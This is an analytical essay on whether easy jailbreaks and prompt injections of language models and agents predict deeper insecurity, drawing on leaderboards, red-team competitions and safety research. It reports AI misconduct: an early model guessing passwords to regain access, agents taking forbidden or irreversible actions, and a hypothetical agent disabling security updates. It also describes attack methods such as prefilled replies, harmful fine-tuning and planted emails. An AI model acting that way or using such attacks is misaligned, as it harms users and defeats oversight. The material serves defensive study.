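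The second company could cut its expected loss to $10,000 by using a better model that lowers the attack success rate from 5% to 1%. A person who checks each payment and catches 90% of the false ones would cut it to $5,000, even with the original model. If the company caps the agent's total payments at $500 a day and discovers each hijack within a day, the expected loss is at most $1,250. The cap has to cover the day's total, because a hijacked agent could otherwise split one large payment into many small ones. A company whose ordinary invoices come to $20,000 couldn't use this cap and would have to rely on the checker.

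An agent that can only read can still do harm. If it can read confidential files and also open web pages or send messages, an attacker may be able to use it to leak them. The company can't take back a leaked file the way a bank can reverse a transfer. The reading agent in the example is fairly safe because its output goes only to a clerk.

Official guidance puts similar weight on permissions. ASD's ACSC writes that privileges "directly determine the level of risk" an agent can introduce, and gives the example of an imagined purchasing agent. The organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts for convenience, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker can now change contracts and approve payments, but only because the agent has such broad access. The logs look normal because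 a trusted agent carried out every action.

The guidance calls for least privilege, meaning that an agent gets only the access its task requires, and for human approval before high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. To protect the ability to recover, ASD's ACSC also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, since investigators need the logs to find out what an attacker did. Overall, it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material for now, which is stricter than the practice of companies that already let agents handle payments.

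### Few people attack

Most people who ignore security advice come to no harm, which is hard to explain if attackers always find the weakest point. Herley explains this partly by how few attackers there are. The internet had about two billion users when he made the argument, so even two million criminals, a generous estimate, would have been outnumbered a thousand to one. Criminals who want money also have to make a profit on average, after covering the costs of failed attacks and finding victims.

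Finding victims can be the expensive part of an attack. Suppose only one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and a thief needs one attack in 20 to succeed to break even. The thief must then find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of people who use their dog's name as a password. Knowing the name would occasionally let a thief into a bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the accounts would yield. An attacker who goes after everyone at once therefore faces something closer to Varian's total-effort case than to his weakest-link case.

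This objection is convincing for small targets and mass fraud, but Herley limits it to criminals who are after money, and accepts that defending against every attack is appropriate in high-assurance settings. Someone who wants to shut down a water company doesn't need to make money from the attack. Herley also considered attacks that need research on each victim too laborious to repeat on a large scale, but language models can now do much of that research. Prompt injection may not even require it, because one instruction on a popular web page can reach every agent that visits. As with spam, the effort barely rises with the number of targets.

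In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, each side's effort cancels the other's, and each side weighs the cost of its effort against what it stands to gain or lose. If the defender's cost is lower relative to its stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to work as hard as it can. When both sides have the same sum of money at stake, the side whose effort costs less has the advantage. Trivial attacks take little effort by definition, so a defender does better with measures that also take little effort, such as a payment cap, than with an endless search for bad wording.

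### Layers behind the model

Hoepman, a computer scientist, argues in *The Weakest Link Fallacy* that engineers build secure systems in layers rather than as chains. A house with a weak lock may also have a burglar alarm, and an intruder has to defeat both. A layer that doesn't stop an attack can still limit the damage. In Hoepman's example, the operator of an electronic purse system compares each card's balance with its spending record, spots forged cards and sends their numbers to every card reader. A thief who has broken a card can use it only until the readers receive its number.

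Layers can make a large difference to AI agents too. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent without safeguards, the attack success rate was 3.70% with extended thinking, compared with 31.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test scenarios in Anthropic's own software. However, a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% could still produce no failures in 129 independent scenarios. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a newer release, reports a further improvement against indirect injection.

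The earlier results for Opus 4.6 are less encouraging. Safeguards reduced the rate at which attacks on the graphical interface succeeded within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a drop of only about a quarter.

A layer of defense adds less protection if it tends to fail on the same attacks as the other layers. If an attack fools the model 5% of the time, and a filter misses 10% of the attacks that fool the model, only 0.5% get through. But the filter may be a language model with similar weaknesses. A filter that catches 90% of all attacks might catch only 30% of the ones that fool the model, and then 3.5% get through. A payment cap is a better second layer in this respect, because the wording of an invoice can't change it unless the agent has permission to alter the cap.

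Despite this objection, a revised form of the weakest-link argument holds. An attacker has to get through every layer on one path but can choose between paths, so the weakest complete path matters more than the weakest part. Suppose emails pass through the model and filter just described, and 0.5% of attacks get through. Uploaded files go to a better-trained model that fails against only 2% of attacks, but no filter backs it up. An attack is then four times as likely to succeed through a file as through an email, even though each layer on the email path is weaker than the model that handles files. Testing each component separately would lead the company to strengthen the email path instead of the file path.

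### Accidents have no attacker

The argument is least useful when there is no attacker. Guidance from ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical agent whose task is to keep a system running as much as possible, and which switches off security updates to avoid restarts. In its review of Opus 5's training, Anthropic found some real cases of the model taking forbidden or possibly irreversible actions without first checking with the user. During an evaluation, an early version that had been accidentally logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

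How many accidents a fault causes depends on how often the faulty task comes up, so the weakest point may cause few or none. If an agent mishandles one refund in 1,000 and processes 10,000 a year, it will make about ten mistakes a year. If it also fails every time on a strange request that no customer ever makes, that fault causes no accidents. An attacker, however, would ignore the refunds and make the strange request every time. A successful trivial attack is therefore weak evidence by itself of how often the agent will go wrong in ordinary use.

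The later steps of the chain still apply to mistakes, because a mistaken payment needs the same permission as a fraudulent one and can be equally hard to recover. Princeton University researchers stress that agents' failures range in severity from a result in the wrong format to a deleted production database. They consider rollback and undo functions especially important where an agent's output takes effect without a person checking it first. They say an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but is unacceptable working alone.

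## Are trivial failures surface bugs that can be patched?

There is good evidence for half of the patchable-bug view: developers can fix many trivial failures. It doesn't follow that the failures are uninformative.

The strongest argument that trivial failures are surface bugs is that developers train and filter against the attacks they know about, so an attack nobody has thought of may work on an otherwise sound system. Once someone reports it, the developer adds it to the training data or adjusts a filter, and it stops working. If this is right, a product's resistance to attack should depend mainly on how much work its developer has put into defences. Resistance should vary widely among products of similar ability and improve quickly once a developer makes an effort.

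### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The best evidence for large differences comes from tests by Timm and colleagues for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group that ranked the safeguards of four leading models in July 2026. Of the 67 building blocks for their attacks, 23 carry the harmful request, for instance inside a story or a document, 21 add pressure, such as a false claim of authority, 17 change the form of the text, and 6 are follow-up messages. The team tested the specialist's 500 attacks and another 1,000 that software had made by combining blocks at random.

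The team tested attacks in three rounds because running every attack on every request would have cost too much. In each of five fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), they first tried an attack on 8 harmful requests. If it worked on half of them, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on the field's full set of 72. The 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak applied to the full set.

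| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exist |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exist |

For cyberattacks alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24. The counts of successful attacks are probably too low, because in a sample that people had also labelled, the automated graders missed about 24% of the successful attacks and counted only about 2% of the failed ones as successes.

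The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true share that would work could still be as high as about 0.3%. With more than 100 million possible combinations, up to 300,000 might work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is a minimum any deployed model should pass and is deliberately not the hardest test possible.

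FAR.AI's central claim is that all of these failures can be fixed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness the team found belongs to a known class of attack that already has a defence, and that other developers already use those defences in their products. It describes security today as "a choice, not a limit of technology." Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence: filters on the model's inputs and outputs, monitors that check its reasoning before it answers, monitors of its internal activity, and training that ranks the developer's instructions above the user's.

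FAR.AI turned these findings into a Minimal Standard, under which no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks should reliably get dangerous help from a model. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but one that fails it lacks protection that competing models already have.

The claim that trivial failures can be patched is well supported for the attacks FAR.AI tested, since two models withstood all of them. But patching can be slow. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025.

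Other testers have found a similar order. In August, F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* (2026) placed Fable 5 at the top of a security company's ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. Companies have since released newer models, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for some of them. In November, a jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the rates were 6.2% and 2.9%. These tests differ from FAR.AI's, so we can't use them to measure how much either company improved, but they do show that OpenAI's lead over Google has persisted in newer models.

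### Effort matters more than intelligence

The UK AI Security Institute has seen the rapid improvement we would expect if trivial failures were patchable bugs. Davies, who works on the institute's jailbreak tests, compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the older one in about 10 minutes with a known public attack. The newer one took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as long.

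Davies attributes progress in resisting attacks more to targeted work, such as separate filters and extra training, than to smarter models. Many people had expected instead that models would become hard to fool once they understood what was going on. In the data from the institute's competition with Gray Swan, Davies found that scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack.

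Davies's team needed about five hours to get one model to help with a narrow set of biological misuse requests, and about 10 minutes to get the same model to help with other harmful requests. The model's general intelligence was the same in both cases, but its developer had put more work into protecting against biological misuse.

This is good evidence that developers can fix weaknesses, but the fixes can be narrow. Someone who tested the model only on biology would have overestimated its resistance in other areas. The institute still broke every model it tried. Davies has seen attackers develop more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress, and expects this to continue. Trivial attacks can therefore disappear while harder ones keep working, and whether the harder ones exploit the same weakness depends on what the developer fixed.

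### Why refusals can be shallow

The case against the patchable-bug view is that many trivial failures share a cause. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) made an early version of this argument. It studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 and traced jailbreaks to two features of training.

One cause of trivial failures is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a message in which refusing conflicts with the other two objectives. The other cause is mismatched generalization, where a model learns a skill in general training that its much narrower safety training doesn't cover. It's as if a hotel had taught a multilingual receptionist, in English, never to give out room numbers, and the receptionist gave one to a guest who asked in Portuguese.

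Wei and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to design new attacks, which succeeded on all 32 harmful requests in a set drawn from the developers' own safety testing. Those were the requests the models should have been best at refusing. When the researchers reversed the instructions that put the objectives in conflict, the attack stopped working. They concluded that jailbreaks were inherent to the training methods of the time and that making models larger wouldn't fix them. The models are long obsolete, but Davies's finding that capability accounts for little of the progress fits that prediction.

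Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed a more specific common cause. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole reply is a product:

P(reply) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

If safety training changes only the probabilities of the first few tokens, the model will usually begin with a refusal and continue refusing. But if anything gets the reply past those tokens without a refusal, the probabilities of the remaining tokens are nearly the same as in a model with no safety training.

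To measure this, the researchers compared a safety-trained model with its untrained version at each position in a harmful reply. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p × ln(p / q),

where p and q are the probabilities that the trained and untrained models give to each possible next token, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose there are only two options, refusing and complying. If training raises the probability of refusing from 10% to 95%, D is about 2. If it leaves the probability at 10%, D is 0. In the Llama and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues examined, D was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the reply.

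In one experiment, models with no safety training had to begin their replies with a short apology and refusal. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, so a few opening words were enough to make these models look safe. In a second experiment, the safety-trained models had to continue replies that already began with harmful text. As that text grew longer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to more than 50%.

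Ordinary training can easily produce this shortcut. People who write example answers for a model don't normally write one that starts to help with a crime and then stops. Later in training, the model is scored on its own replies. Its replies to harmful requests nearly always begin with a refusal, so it gets almost no training in recovering from a bad start.

Qi and colleagues argue that shallow refusals help explain several attacks that look unrelated: writing the start of the model's reply for it, searching for text that makes the model likely to open by agreeing, sampling many replies under unusual settings, and briefly retraining the model. In their retraining test, six small updates on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's output changed most in the first few tokens. A developer who blocked only one of these attacks would leave the others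 open.

The problem hasn't gone away. In May 2026, Struppek and colleagues broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro by writing the start of its answers for it. Shallow refusals would explain why this worked, though an attack success rate can't establish the cause by itself.

But a common cause may also be fixable. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and it became more resistant to several of the attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a larger effect from training in stages. Across three models, this suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall as a standard method did, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the signal of harm in a model's internal state grows clearer as a harmful reply continues,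 if the state is read at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A defence can use that signal to stop a reply already under way.

These jailbreaks share a defect, so the patchable-bug view is wrong to treat them as separate bugs, but its opponents can't assume that the defect is permanent. It matters whether a developer has blocked one attack or deepened the training that several attacks exploit.

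### Instructions and data

Prompt injection attacks share a cause that may be permanent. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained this cause in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* by comparing prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection.

Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If developers carelessly insert what a visitor types into a form directly into a command, a malicious visitor can type text that the database runs as a command, and may be able to copy or alter all its records. This attack is called SQL injection. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites.

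A language model does not separate instructions from data in this way. It receives the operator's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to give it less weight, but these measures only make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

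David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a component with special privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them, like a caretaker who unlocks an office for a stranger with a good story. Ordinary software can be redesigned to prevent this, but he argues that designers should assume it will sometimes happen with a language model and limit the consequences. For example, an agent reading an email from a stranger should have no more privileges than the stranger. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

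Two weeks later, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which compares prompt injection to scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Experts quoted in Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) described the risk as a feature rather than a bug.

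OpenAI nevertheless defended patching. The company had trained a language model to attack the agent by rewarding it for successful attacks. The model could test an attack in a simulator, see how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise the attack before settling on it. It found kinds of attack that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office message, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company expects that repeating this process will make attacks steadily harder, though it can't guarantee that none will work.

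The later browser results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that failure rates can fall a long way. That may be enough for an agent that sorts newsletters, but an agent that can empty a bank account still needs limits that don't depend on the model.

Some agent failures come from ordinary software bugs rather than from confusing data with instructions. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) describes four attacks on agents that researchers published within about ten days in July, and argues that none was a lone bug. Yet in one of them, another browser extension could set off tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome because the product didn't check that a click came from the user. A programmer can fix that by adding the check. An agent can have both kinds of fault, and readers can't tell from a report that it "was hacked" which kind to expect again.

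### Repairing superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is an unusually clean test of fixing one weakness at a time. Players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for years, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described a simple way to beat them. The attacker gets the program to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which the program misjudges as safe until it's too late to save. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

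Such a flaw should have been easy to repair in Go. The weakness was well understood, the number of legal moves is limited, and even a novice can learn to defend against the trick. Making a Go program harder to exploit also doesn't weaken its ordinary play, whereas a chat model that refuses more attacks may also refuse more honest users. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs to KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program.

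KataGo's developer had already tried the most direct repair by adding examples of the trick to the program's training. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker. But after the researchers trained that attacker further against the repaired program, it won 92% of games with a slight variation on the same trick. This extra training took 8% as much computing power as the repair. Another attacker found a different exploit, in which the program needlessly gives away two stones.

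For the second repair, the researchers spent nine rounds training an attacker to beat the program and training the program to resist it. The final program usually beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program, beat it in 81% of games. The third repair replaced the program's type of neural network, and the new program also lost to attacks that used ring-shaped groups.

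Nearly all the reliable new attacks were versions of the original one. The differences between them were minor to a person, but each was new enough to defeat a program that had seen thousands of the others. The repairs taught the program to recognise examples, but not the general fact about rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect this happens because such programs learn by playing against copies of themselves, which share the same blind spot.

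Evidence from language models is similar. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, but not the underlying methods. Their comparison of two Grok models suggests a partial repair. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology against Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5, but the newer model had about as many weaknesses, or more, in the other four fields. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, got past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

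The comparison with Go has limits. Finding a new attack took a lot of computing, although using it afterwards could be trivial. The attackers could also play against an unchanging program as often as they liked, while a company can close suspicious accounts and update its product. The most important difference is that the Go repairs all changed the program itself, whereas the strongest language-model products also have separate filters and monitors that can stop a harmful answer even when the model has been fooled. Gleave, who worked on both the Go study and FAR.AI's ranking, was fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

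The Go results show that a system can pass every test built from a known attack and still have the weakness that made the attack work, but they don't show that patching is hopeless for language models.

### An unpatched failure as evidence about the developer

If the patchable-bug view is right that a particular failure is easy to fix, then leaving it in a product long after competitors have fixed it reflects badly on the company, and more so the easier the fix is.

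Some invented figures show why. Suppose one developer in four is careless. Before anyone knows how to stop an attack, it works on 95% of careless developers' products and 90% of careful developers'. A successful attack then raises the chance that the developer is careless only from 25% to 26%. Once a fix is widely known, the attack still works on 80% of careless developers' products but only 10% of careful developers'. A successful attack then raises the chance that the developer is careless from 25% to 73%.

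When SQL injection was new, vulnerable websites were common. Today, a vulnerable site suggests that its builders ignored advice that has been standard for years, and a buyer would be right to wonder what else they ignored. The public jailbreak that worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro is comparable, particularly since DeepSeek couldn't recall the model's weights after releasing them and so had more reason to check beforehand.

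No developer has a complete fix for prompt injection, so one successful injection isn't much evidence of carelessness. But the advice to limit an agent's privileges is public, and following it doesn't require new research. A company whose agent reads strangers' emails and can also make unlimited payments has ignored that advice, even if nobody has yet exploited the agent.

An unpatched failure can have more innocent explanations. A developer might have started work on safeguards later than its competitors, or judged that a filter would block too many honest users, as Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 did during ordinary coding. A developer might also have chosen to allow more requests than its competitors do, but that doesn't explain FAR.AI's results well. Without a jailbreak, every model refused almost all the chemical and explosives requests, the two fields where experts disagreed most about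 what was harmful.

A failure may also go unpatched because nobody told the developer about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe inconsistent channels for reporting jailbreaks, confidentiality agreements that keep findings from the public, and usage policies that researchers may break just by testing a model. They add that companies have an incentive to play down what researchers find. This weakens the inference from a single unpatched failure, but a company that makes failures hard to report is partly responsible for not hearing about them. The same obstacles mean that a system with no publicly reported failures may still be insecure.

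Care in one area may not extend to others, either. Davies's team took five hours to break the model on biology and 10 minutes on other topics. Its developer was careful about biology, just as BP's managers were careful about slips and falls. Researchers would have to check directly whether companies that block jailbreaks also build agents that behave safely.

### Patching only the published tests

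Because buyers and journalists read rankings, developers may fix what a ranking measures and little else. The number of such rankings is growing. On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. The index also checks that models still answer harmless requests, so a developer can't get a high score by making its model refuse everything.

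Patching to the test makes a pass much less informative, but a failure is still strong evidence of carelessness. In the example above, where a fix is widely known, a pass lowers the chance that a developer is careless from 25% to 7%. Suppose that careless developers then start patching the published test, so that only 20% of them fail it, along with 2% of careful ones. A pass now lowers the chance of carelessness only to 21%. A failure still raises it to 77%, because a developer who fails has neglected even the published attacks.

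Grok's recent results show how hard it can be to interpret a pass. Grok 4.5 entered F5's ranking in last place in August. A later edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 third, with a security score of 93.31 against 98.00 for the leader, Claude Sonnet 5. The score could have risen because SpaceXAI built much better safeguards, which would strongly support the patchable-bug view, or because it trained the model on the kinds of attack that F5 uses.

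New attacks can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose two products each fail against 1% of the published attacks, but on unpublished attacks of the same general kinds, one fails 2% of the time and the other 30%. The second product's developer has mostly patched the specific attacks that were published. FAR.AI can partly guard against this by drawing new combinations of attack components, and it withheld some of its attacks, but developers could still focus on the components.

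Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and gathers new attacks through public competitions. In the one that ended on November 27, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About three quarters of the participants never broke a model, which suggests that many easy tricks have stopped working, but the rest succeeded more than 157,000 times.

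## Does failing an easy attack predict failing a harder one?

A model that fails against easy attacks will usually fail against harder ones too, but withstanding easy attacks doesn't rule out failing against harder ones. This matters to a buyer who has seen results only for easy attacks, because an attacker who wants the money badly enough will keep trying after a developer has blocked those.

### Two public competitions

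Much of the evidence comes from two competitions on Gray Swan's public platform, where people won prizes for making agents break their rules.

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which drew the 1.8 million attempts described earlier, ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, so the models it tested are now old. Each of its 44 scenarios had an agent, simulated tools, a set of rules and a specific violation for the attacker to cause, such as getting a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that participants caused every kind of violation in all 22 models. Hidden instructions worked nearly five times as often as attacks typed to the agent. The gap was widest for attacks meant to make the agent misuse a tool, where hidden instructions worked 36.8% of the time and typed attacks worked 4.2% of the time.

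The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena followed in late 2025 and tested only hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 271,600 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Some agents used tools for shopping, healthcare or finance, some wrote code, and some operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

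Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants' attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 counted scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The success rates understate how often agents did something harmful, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also gave no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its success rate for attacks.

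In other ways, the competition made the attacker's job unusually easy. Participants could read the conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to guess or find out much of this. But participants had only one turn to succeed, so the results don't cover attacks that build up gradually.

### Replaying attacks on other models

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that beat one model also beat others. They collected 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them against all 13 models and two others. They then grouped the results by the model each attack had originally beaten.

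| Attacks that had beaten | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% against each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% against weaker models |

Attacks that worked on the most robust model also worked on every other model about half the time or more. Those that worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked well on other weak models but hardly ever on the strongest. An attack doesn't always work twice even on the same model, so a transfer rate of 100% is unlikely.

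In the 2025 competition, attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to beat the others, and the organisers suggested measuring an attack's strength by how widely it transfers. The strong attacks they replayed also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't taken part.

Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack that overcomes strong safety training has to exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that it also works on other models because they share that weakness. Simpler tricks work on weak models, but stronger models have learned to resist them. A single template, with a few words changed each time, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against 9 models, which supports the idea of a shared weakness. However, one participant submitted all 63 versions, so the result is poor evidence of how many people could have found the template.

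The range of 44% to 81% may exaggerate how well strong attacks transfer. It is based on only 44 attacks, all from the minority of scenarios in which anyone beat Opus 4.5. If those were the easiest scenarios to attack, other models would have done badly in them whatever the attack. Participants could also try an attack on one model and then adapt it for another, so some of the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 may already have worked on other models.

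### What a failure and a pass are worth

Suppose every attack had a fixed strength, every model had a fixed resistance, and an attack worked whenever its strength exceeded the model's resistance. A model that fell to an attack of strength 3 would also fall to attacks of strength 4 and 5. If it withstood the attack, its resistance would be at least 3, but it might still fall to an attack of strength 4.

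Real models follow this pattern only roughly, so failing an easy attack makes failing a harder one likely but not certain. In an invented example, an easy attack succeeds against 40 of 100 products. A harder attack succeeds against 36 of those 40 (90%) and 30 of the other 60 (50%).

| Result on the easy attack | Products | Fall to the harder attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 40 | 36 | 90% |
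| Passed | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| All products | 100 | 66 | 66% |

If a product fails the easy attack, the chance that the harder attack will work on it rises from 66% to 90%, which multiplies the odds by about 4.6. If it passes, the chance drops to 50%, which cuts the odds roughly in half. The buyer has good reason to avoid the products that failed, but the harder attack would still work on half of those that passed.

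A model can pass a test and still be vulnerable to other attacks. Opus 4.5 withstood every replayed attack that had beaten Qwen3 VL, so it would have scored perfectly on a test made up of those attacks. People still beat it in about a third of the competition's scenarios.

Failing an easy attack is less informative when attackers can try as often as they like. Every model in the 2025 competition eventually committed every violation, so an easy test could have helped predict only how many tries an attacker would need.

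The ranking of models by attack success rate also contains information that a general capability score doesn't. Across the Arena's 13 models, the correlation between attack success rate and score on a test of advanced science was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models were more robust, with Opus 4.5 ahead of Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet ahead of Haiku 4.5.

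Strong attacks transfer to weaker models, so a published method for beating the most robust model on the market becomes a trivial attack on most others. A company that chooses a weaker agent, assuming nobody would bother to attack it, should still expect attacks developed for other targets.

### One message or a whole conversation

Many safety tests send a model one message and grade the reply. Real attackers can rephrase a request after a refusal, split it into innocent-looking parts or work up to it gradually. If the lopsided pattern holds here too, models that fail on one message should also fail in longer conversations, but some that pass could still fail in them.

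Cisco tested 15 closed models with single-message attacks and with attacks that adapted over several messages. Each model received 2,006 single messages, and Cisco used a further 1,456 conversations for the adaptive attacks. Cisco sells security software for AI systems, so it has an interest in finding that models need outside protection. The table gives some of the success rates.

| Model | Single message | Several messages |
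|---|---|---|
| Claude family | 2.19–3.64% | 11.16–16.20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 and the Claude models performed almost the same on single messages, but GPT-5.4 failed considerably more often than the Claude models in longer conversations. This fits the view that passing an easy test is weak evidence that a model will pass a harder one. Gemini 3 Pro did badly on single messages and much worse in longer conversations, which fits the view that failing an easy test predicts failing a harder one.

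Nova 2 Lite is an exception. It failed on about a third of the single messages, yet it had the lowest failure rate of all 15 models in conversation. Cisco's single messages and conversations may have asked for different things. Single messages succeeded most often in categories that included profanity and specialised advice, and a model could allow swearing but refuse when a conversation drifts towards something dangerous. Whatever the reason, tests of resistance to attack don't all measure the same thing, and a failure predicts further failures best when both attacks are aimed at the same kind of harm.

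A model's settings also affect how often attacks succeed. The longer attacks succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 88.30% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on. Buyers therefore learn very little from a figure measured in a different configuration from the one they deploy.

The AI company Reflection made a similar comparison for agents with simulated tools in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In the easy version, Reflection placed 13 open-weight models partway through a task, where the next step would be harmful, and recorded whether they took it. In the hard version, a language model played a malicious user who began with a legitimate request and then pressed for something harmful, adapting to the agent's replies over up to 15 turns.

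| Result in the fixed scenarios | Models | Average harmful compliance under pressure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never took the harmful step | 8 | 16% | 4.4–37.0% |
| Took it at least once | 5 | 35% | 13.7–52.7% |

The five models that failed the easy version did more than twice as badly on the harder one, on average, as the eight that never failed it, although none of the five had failed the easy version more than 7.3% of the time. But the eight with perfect scores still differed widely under pressure. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave in 4.4% of the time, and Inkling 1T 37.0%. The rank correlation between the two versions is about 0.57, which is barely more than chance could produce with only 13 models, several of them from the same developers.

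Some of the increase under pressure comes from stricter grading. An agent could fail the hard version by taking one step towards the harmful goal, even if it later refused to continue. Stricter grading can't explain why some models with perfect scores did so much worse than others, since Reflection graded them all the same way.

### What the newest models' results add

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which reports tests of its abilities and safety. Recent cards show large improvements in resisting prompt injection on a single try. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, attacks on Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 0.43% of the time when it operated a computer, compared with 17.8% for Opus 4.6. In browser tests without added safeguards, the rates were 0.68% for Mythos Preview and 80.41% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic later reported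 that Mythos 5 had the best score yet on one of Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmarks.

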